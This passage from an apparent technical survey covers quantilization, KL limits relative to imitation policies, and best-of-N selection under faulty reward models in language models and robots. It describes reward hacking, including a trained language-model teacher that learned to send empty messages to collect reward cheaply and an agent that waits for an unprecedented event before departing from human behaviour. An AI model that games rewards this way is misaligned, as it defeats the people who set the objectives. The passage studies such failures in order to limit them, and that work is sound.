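This agent makes one random choice and keeps it forever. Suppose 100 states pass the threshold and one of them is corrupt. An agent that picks once has a 1% chance of settling in the corrupt state. An agent that picks afresh every day also spends 1% of its time there on average, but it has a 63% chance of visiting at least once within 100 days. If a single visit can do irreversible damage, picking once is much safer. If harm grows with time spent in the corrupt state, the two methods do equal harm on average, and picking afresh avoids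 the small chance of staying there forever.

Before choosing, however, the agent visits every state at least once, including the corrupt ones. In the model, the agent can always leave a state again, and the guarantee covers only long-run average reward. The result therefore offers little reassurance if exploring the wrong state could cause a disaster.

Softmax Q-learning, which applies exponential weights at every step, performed poorly in the gridworld. It earned an average true reward of 0.03 with one goal tile, 0.07 with two and 0.11 with four, while the quantilizing agent earned at least 0.67 with four. Part of the reason may be that the weights depend on long-run value. The experiment gave each step's reward 90% of the weight of the step before, so an agent that stays on a tile with a false reward of 1 expects a total of 10. One corrupted reward can therefore change an action's long-run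 value by 10, even though no single reward exceeds 1. At the experiment's temperature of 2, this corresponds to an ε of 5 for every step.

In realistic tasks, an agent can rarely earn reward by staying in one state. Everitt and colleagues' more general agent samples among policies that collect reward in different states, but its guarantee weakens when the agent has to spend time travelling. If an agent can spend only a fifth of its time in rewarding states, its average observed reward is at most 0.2, and the bound allows a loss of at least 0.8 per step.

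### Quantilal control: limiting the states an agent reaches

Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control extends quantilization to an agent that moves through a known, finite set of states. Each state has a reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. The penalty can be any whose average under the base policy is at most 1, and a number η sets its weight. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

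As in Taylor's derivation from small average errors, an adversary does the most damage where the ratio is largest, here by putting the whole penalty on one state. The agent's worst-case result is therefore

average reward − η × (largest ratio between the agent's and the base policy's share of time in any state).

Kosoy's penalty limits how much more likely an agent is than the base policy to reach a state, instead of limiting the ratio for each action. In a maze with ten left-or-right turns, where only turning right every time leads to a dangerous room, a base policy that turns at random gets there one time in 1,024. If the agent can make each turn at most twice as likely as the base policy does, it can still turn right every time and always reach the room. Kosoy's penalty applies to the full ratio of 1,024 between the two probabilities of reaching it.

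The best policy usually has to be random. Suppose an agent can enter any of 100 rooms and stay there, the base policy picks rooms uniformly, and the rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the agent always enters the best room, that room's ratio is 100. With η = 0.005, the worst-case result is 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. Picking at random among the ten best rooms lowers the ratio to 10 and raises the worst-case result to about 0.9. Ordinary reward maximization never requires randomness, because some deterministic policy always achieves the highest average reward.

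In the room example, the agent can divide its time among the states in any way, and the result is an ordinary quantilizer. In general, the layout of the environment restricts which divisions are possible, so taking the top fraction of states no longer works. Kosoy showed that if the weight on rewards shrinks by a constant factor each step, the best policy depends only on the current state. Linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can still find such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

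The penalties still add up over time, so the method covers patterns of behaviour only if the state description includes them. If the state in the trading example contains only the current share price, a dangerous sequence of trades looks harmless. Including the whole record of trades would fix this, but a million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, far too many for an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states. The designer also needs an accurate model of the environment and of how often the base policy visits each state.

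### When the base policy is only an imitation

All these limits are relative to a trusted base policy, but for language models the base policy is a learned imitation of human writing. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping an agent close to an imitation does not keep it close to the people being imitated.

Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it one time in 200 because its training data don't rule out that people would. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only about 0.005, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training objective. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from it but an infinite KL divergence from the people. Capping the probability ratio doesn't help, since a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make an action up to 100 times as likely as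 the imitator does, and so could press the button half the time.

Over a long sequence, the agent can choose when to exploit this doubt about human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that people behave as they always have, and another is that they do so only until a particular event first happens, then maximize the agent's reward. Until the event happens, both explanations fit the data equally well, so the first has more weight only because its program is shorter. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight.

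An agent can wait for the event and then follow the second explanation. This adds at most about 20 bits (14 nats) of KL divergence in total, however long the agent continues, because after a few steps the imitator also predicts the new behaviour. The average divergence per step can therefore become tiny while the agent's behaviour stays completely unlike a person's.

More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but the agent needs only one simple event that hasn't. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A KL limit that keeps the agent safe can therefore grow only about that slowly.

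They consider a total variation limit even worse than a KL limit, which at least gives zero probability to any action the base policy would never take. Under a total variation limit, the agent raises the probability only of the actions that maximize its score, even when the base policy is a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation. Mixtral, an open-weight model, played the student and also served as the base policy. Another model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, and the teacher received this rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the teacher had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

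With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, each of which received a neutral reward of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so the teacher could collect many of these rewards. It used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because the base model now assigned silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher behaved similarly but less consistently.

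When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations, it chose the base model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty turns were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average KL divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

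A budget of 10 nats can make behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from human behaviour than one would expect from its budget. A ratio cap of 100 on the whole conversation would have kept the probability of a pattern that rare below 0.5%.

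The experiment supports the theory's claim that switching to simple behaviour incurs little penalty. It does not test whether high-reward behaviour is simple in general, since silence earned high reward here only because of how the reward worked. The researchers did only seven training runs and excluded one that had learned too little. Mixtral is also far from the ideal imitator in the proof.

### An imitator that can ask for help

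Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy. It keeps every explanation of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one plausible explanation implies that people never press the button, the base policy never presses it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

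If the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, no action has a higher probability under this base policy than under the real human policy. Any KL limit or ratio cap relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the human policy. Requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important explanation.

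In a LessWrong discussion, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. A person can judge that curing malaria or winning a chess game is good without recognizing the steps that lead there. Another commenter replies that if an agent can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The objection is reasonable, and the paper accepts that staying close to human behaviour could limit superhuman performance. But a reward model also has the least data about new kinds of steps.

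A commenter also suggests applying KL penalties at several scales, to individual tokens and to a summary of the whole text. A summary would make a teacher's repeated silence obvious even when each silent turn incurs only a small penalty. The commenter says this would need testing, and the summary-level penalty still wouldn't cover a harmful pattern that the summary leaves out.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, address new situations without using an imitator as the base policy. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a large negative reward is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it has much to lose, so it avoids new schemes that might lead to the negative reward. When its predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's average performance eventually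 matches or exceeds that of its best mentor, and that no sufficiently simple kind of event happens for the first time while the agent is in control. The second result blocks the strategy of waiting for a simple, unprecedented event, but it relies on the mentors acting safely when something new happens.

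## Best-of-N selection in language models and robots

Best-of-N optimizes a language model's answers after a prompt arrives, without changing the model. The system draws N answers from the model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. Robots can choose among candidate movements in the same way. Picking the highest score involves no randomness, but an answer can be returned only if it is among the N draws, which limits how much a wrong score can raise its probability.

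The chance that an answer a appears at least once in N draws is at most N × π0(a). Best-of-N therefore has a ratio cap of N, and by the same argument as for quantilizers, its expected harm is at most N times the base policy's. The cap holds for any rule that returns one of the N draws, however the rule adjusts the scores or breaks ties, and even when scores have no upper limit.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base policy

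Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let F(a) be the base policy's probability of drawing an answer that scores no higher than a, and G(a) its probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-N returns a with probability

F(a)^N − G(a)^N,

because all N draws must score no higher than a, but they can't all score lower.

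When every answer is individually unlikely, best-of-N selection makes an answer at rank u about N × u^(N − 1) times as likely as before. The rank u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. With N = 100, the top answer becomes 100 times as likely and an answer at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, while an answer at the 95th percentile becomes less likely than before.

The KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N − 1) ln u under the new policy. Since ln u averages −1/N there, the result is

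ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or about 3.6 for N = 100. Many earlier papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. With just two equally likely answers, for example, the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact if scores vary continuously and every answer has its own score. Mroueh also bounds the chi-squared divergence by (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), which is roughly N/2 when N is large.

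A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same ratio cap as best-of-N. The table compares the two on the example with 10,000 answers, with ties going to the corrupted answer.

| N, or 1/q | Chance of the corrupted answer, best-of-N | Same, quantilizer | Mean true quality, best-of-N | Same, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.908 | 0.949 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.904 | 0.900 |
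| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 0.37 | 0 |

With a ratio cap of 100, the quantilizer has a mean score of 0.995 and best-of-N has 0.990. Best-of-100 gives only 63% of its probability to the top 1% of answers. Best-of-N would need 199 draws to reach a mean of 0.995, which would nearly double the harm bound. Drawing 1,000 answers and picking at random among the ten best keeps the ratio cap at 100 and raises the mean score to about 0.9945, but it takes ten times as much computing power as best-of-100.

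With very large N, best-of-N has the advantage in true quality because its draws may miss the corrupted answer.

Best-of-N has a finite ε here because the lowest-scoring answer can still win if every draw is that answer. But with N = 100, moving an answer from the lowest score to the highest raises its probability of being selected from 10^(−400) to about 1%, so ε is about 916, which is too large to be useful.

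Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimizing against a learned reward model affects quality. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained other reward models to predict its preferences. According to Mroueh, the learned score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, while the gold reward eventually declined.

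The square root of the KL divergence also sets a theoretical limit on how much the score can rise. If scores under the base policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than σ × √(2 × KL). For best-of-100 this limit is 2.7σ, and normally distributed scores rise by 2.5σ. The limit applies only to the score, and quality may not rise with it.

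### When more answers make things worse

In the 10,000-answer example, mean quality peaks at about N = 100. Beyond that, each further draw lowers mean quality because the higher chance of drawing the corrupted answer outweighs the benefit of having another answer to choose from.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* examines when such a fall is inevitable. It replaces scores with ranks and considers the true reward at each rank. As N grows, best-of-N concentrates on higher ranks, so average true reward must eventually fall if true reward declines toward the very top of the ranking.

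In one of the paper's examples, true reward is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), where u is the answer's percentile by score, and it peaks at the 92nd percentile. Scaled so that the peak is 1, true reward averages 0.19 for a single random answer, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.32 for best-of-80 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000, even though the mean score keeps rising with N.

The paper's main theorem is the stronger claim that, for any bounded true reward, the average has at most one turning point as N grows. This is too strong. Suppose true reward is 1 between the 40th and 60th percentiles and between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. The average rises from 0.209 for a single answer to 0.218 for N = 2, falls to 0.085 for N = 8, rises to 0.685 for N = 200, and eventually falls toward 0. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The theorem does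 hold if true reward rises up to some rank and falls above it.

### Soft best-of-N and best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N draws N answers and chooses among them with the exponential mechanism, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It follows the base policy at very high temperatures and becomes ordinary best-of-N at very low ones.

The answer still has to be among the draws, so the ratio cap of N still applies. The cap removes a weakness of the full exponential mechanism, which at β = 0.01 gave the corrupted answer about 60% of the time once that answer's score reached 1.05. At the same temperature, soft best-of-100 gives it at most 1% of the time, whatever its score.

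Best-of-Poisson randomizes the number of draws instead. The system draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and takes the best of that many answers. An answer at rank u becomes

(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1 − u))

times as likely, so the ratio cap is μ + 1, which is also the average number of draws. According to the paper's calculations, the KL divergence is within about 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average rank. Best-of-Poisson therefore comes very close to the policy that KL-regularized training on ranks aims for, without any training.

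Ordinary best-of-N, however, is close to that policy. Best-of-Poisson with an average of 100 draws has a KL divergence of 3.605, and best-of-100 has 3.615 at almost the same average rank. The practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that μ can take any value, so a developer can choose settings between one draw and two.

### Tuning the randomness

The paper's tuning method, HedgeTune, searches for the value of N, μ or the temperature that gives the highest average true reward. It needs a sample of answers that have both a score and a judgment of true reward, perhaps from a better model that is too expensive to use every time. From this sample, it estimates how average true reward changes with the setting and finds where the rate of change is zero.

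For soft best-of-N, that happens when the covariance between rank and true reward within a draw, with each answer weighted by its chance of being chosen, averages zero across draws. As long as this average is positive, lowering the temperature improves true reward.

The method assumes there is a single turning point. In the counterexample above, a search that starts from small N would stop around N = 2, with an average true reward of 0.218, although N = 255 gives about 0.70. The sample can also miss important errors. If it omits the corrupted answer in the 10,000-answer example, as most samples of a thousand would, HedgeTune will indicate that a larger N is always better.

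The researchers first tested the approach on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They reversed the relation between score and true reward among the highest-scoring summaries, so that the better ones scored lower. They measured performance as the probability that the chosen summary was at least 10% better than a random one. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N at its best temperature outperformed ordinary best-of-N by 10% from about N = 50 onward. Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could pick the best temperature for each N, which a developer usually can't do.

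For a more realistic test, they trained small reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. A separate reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward, and in half of the settings the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong. Each trained model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In the runs where ordinary best-of-N first improved and then declined, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak without the later decline, and stopping at the right N also worked. In runs where the scores always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was the base policy itself.

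### A guarantee that does not weaken with N

Best-of-N uses one number, N, to set both how many answers to examine and how strongly to trust the scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the drawbacks of combining the two, assuming that the scores have a mean squared error v under the base policy.

The chi-squared bound for best-of-N and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limit the average error of the chosen answer to

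√(N²/(2N − 1)) × √v,

which is about √(N × v/2). In the 10,000-answer example, v is 0.0001, so the limit for N = 100 is 0.07. The actual average error is only 0.01, because the ratio cap restricts what one rare answer can contribute. But if the reward model instead overrated each of the top 1% of answers by 0.1, v would be the same and the average error would be about 0.063. For a given mean squared error, many moderate errors near the top can do more damage than one huge error.

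A larger N also makes it more likely that the draws include a good answer. The guarantee therefore contains one term that shrinks with N and another that grows. How quickly the first one shrinks depends on coverage, or how often the base policy already gives good answers. Let C be the average ratio between a good target policy's probabilities and the base policy's, under the target policy. With the best possible N, and ignoring logarithmic factors and the range of the rewards, Huang and colleagues guarantee that best-of-N falls short of the target by at most about

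(C × v)^(1/3).

They also construct cases in which no choice of N improves on this dependence on v. The best possible guarantee for any method is about √(C × v). If C × v is 0.001, the first expression gives 0.1 and the second about 0.03.

Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method if the target policy has a low ratio cap and N is somewhat larger than that cap. This covers many tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. The target in these tasks can be the base policy restricted to right answers. This restriction raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so the average ratio equals the largest one.

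Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles of N. It draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate the weights that a chi-squared penalty would give. Answers that score below a threshold get zero weight, and the method sets this threshold so that the average weight is 1. It then goes through a batch of N answers one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

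If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is set so that the top answer becomes 100 times as likely, the threshold is 0.98 and the mean score is 0.993. The mean is 0.990 for best-of-100 and 0.995 for the quantilizer that also makes answers at most 100 times as likely.

More draws only bring the method closer to this fixed policy, so its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the method needs on the order of ten draws, times a logarithmic factor. Sampling from a KL-regularized policy in the same way could take about 22,000 draws.

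Huang and colleagues tested both methods with N = 8,192 on grade-school math (GSM8K), the math and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU), and harder math problems (MATH). The base policy was the small language model Phi-3-Mini. Each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base policy, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-N.

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
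|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-N in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points on MMLU and MATH. The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than no selection. The setup also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers chose its best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. They suspect the gap is small because these tasks are graded only on the final answer, and they expect a larger gap where the reasoning is graded too.

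### Correcting the scores instead

Randomizing guards against errors in all high scores equally. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the method of Huang and colleagues for this, arguing that it is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. The paper's own method, called caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers and then picks the answer with the highest score.

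To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base policy. The network is less accurate on unusual answers, so its prediction error indicates how unusual an answer is. This training needs prompts but no human labels.

The researchers drew up to 512 answers per prompt from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with OASST. They trained the network only on GSM8K prompts, so the other two benchmarks test whether the penalty works on unfamiliar tasks. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

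| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the two worked best and removed most of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked better than correcting it, because the penalty can make a misleading score less harmful but can't make it informative.

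On a GSM8K question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, detailed and wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another question, the penalty moved a short correct answer from 976th place to first. The long answer also did not follow the instructions for formatting the final result, so some of the gain may come from a preference for the expected format.

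The choice of features greatly affects accuracy. When the researchers had the network predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, versus 81.0% for the best setting of caution in the same test. A larger network that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately also did worse than a small one. The researchers think it became too good at reproducing the features of unusual answers, which then no longer stood out.

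The paper also proves that caution beats best-of-N in a simplified setting where the reward model scores some features of an answer correctly and the rest incorrectly. A similar case shows how large the gain could be. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1. Best-of-100 then picks an answer with an average quality of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the scores had no errors. Randomizing cannot recover this difference, because it adds no information about which scores are wrong.

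Caution has the opposite weakness, because its penalty barely lowers the score of a badly overrated answer that looks ordinary. The method then picks that answer whenever it is among the draws, and the ratio cap of N is the only protection.

### Robots with a faulty checker

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such a model samples several possible movements and a faulty checker picks one. They ran all their experiments in simulation, which let them control the checker's errors and see what each chosen movement actually did.

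At each decision, the robot's policy proposes N short sequences of movements. The checker simulates the first five control steps of each sequence and scores it on safety and on progress on the task. The safety score drops with every predicted violation, such as touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand, or grasping an object in the wrong place. The robot carries out the first five steps of the sequence with the highest average of the two scores, then repeats the process.

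An attempt can last 200 control steps, or 40 decisions. The ratio cap is N for each decision, so with 75 candidates the joint cap for a whole attempt can reach 75^40, or about 10^75. The harm bound for the attempt is therefore too loose to be useful, and only experiments can show how safe the robot is.

The researchers tested 60 cases (20 tasks at three levels of difficulty), with ten attempts per case and N set to 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. They introduced one of three errors into the checker. The first added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. None of the errors affected the movements the robot actually carried out.

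With an accurate checker, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of attempts with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. Averaged over the three errors, a faulty checker raised safe completion only to 47.0% and cut violations only to 9.1%, so it provided about a fifth of the accurate checker's reduction in violations.

In some groups of tasks, more candidates led to worse results. For the easiest obstacle-avoidance tasks with noisy positions, increasing the candidates from 30 to 75 raised the average predicted score from 0.182 to 0.202, but the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217, and safe completion dropped from 32% to 20%. In the hardest tasks near human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly in the checker's simulation, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The drop remained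 when the researchers increased the attempts per case to 18.

Individual tasks showed larger swings. When the robot had to put down a banana, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, although it completed the task every time. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, and Khattar and colleagues picked the examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that reversals can happen but not how common they are.

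### Unsafe movements that look safe

The checker can pick an unsafe movement even when it predicts the violation, because progress on the task may outweigh the penalty. In the paper's formula, one predicted violation lowers the combined score by 0.1, while a successful new grasp raises it by 0.2. Rejecting every movement with a predicted violation would solve this problem.

It would not help when the checker wrongly predicts that a movement is safe. Such a movement has the same perfect safety score as a safe one, so no filter based on the checker's predictions can separate them. With more candidates, it is more likely that one of them is unsafe but looks safe and makes good progress. Progress and safety often conflict in these tasks, for example when the quickest way to the goal passes too close to an obstacle.

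To count these mistakes, the researchers took saved decisions from the 40 easier cases with noisy positions, rejected every candidate with a predicted violation, and chose the remaining candidate with the best progress score. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may have occurred because the researchers left 268 decisions out of the 5-candidate count, as none of the candidates looked safe. With 75 candidates, at least one always looked safe, so the count included situations that were probably more dangerous.

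Under ordinary selection, the trend was the same for both errors in the arm's response. Unsafe movements that the checker had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

### Too little randomness and too much

Khattar and colleagues then tried soft best-of-N with 75 candidates. They tested temperatures of 1/16, 1/8, 1/2 and 2 times the typical spread of scores among the candidates for one decision. Their β is the inverse of this multiple, so a larger β means less randomness. For each error, the table compares always choosing the top-scoring candidate with the soft setting they highlight.

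| Error in the checker | Temperature, relative to spread | Safe completion, top score → soft | Attempts with a violation, top score → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 1/16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 1/8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 1/2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Always choosing the top-scoring action gave up about 4 percentage points of safe completion under the first two errors, because the robot followed overestimated scores. At a temperature of twice the spread, selection was so random that the robot ignored most of the useful information in the scores and lost most of its gain over the unsteered policy, which completed 43.8% of attempts safely.

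These gains are uncertain. Each percentage comes from 600 attempts, so a difference of 4 points is only about 1.5 standard errors, and the table shows the most favourable of four temperatures. The two best results are higher than the 49.8% that an accurate checker achieved by always taking the top score. That could be chance, or the accurate checker's top score could be misleading too, since the checker looks only five steps ahead.

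Randomizing probably helped least with noisy positions because those scores contained little information. The spread in scores among candidates was 0.110 with noise and about 0.024 with the other two errors. If the real differences between candidates were about the same size in all three conditions, noise accounted for about 95% of the variance in scores, and nearly all the top candidates were overrated.

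The researchers also fitted new weights for safety and progress in the checker, separately for each error, using the accurate scores of saved candidates. In the hardest tasks near human hands, soft selection completed 43 of 50 attempts safely with the new weights, compared with 34 of 50 with the original weights. Across all test cases, however, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, and fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but so did violations, from 8.5% to 9.2%.
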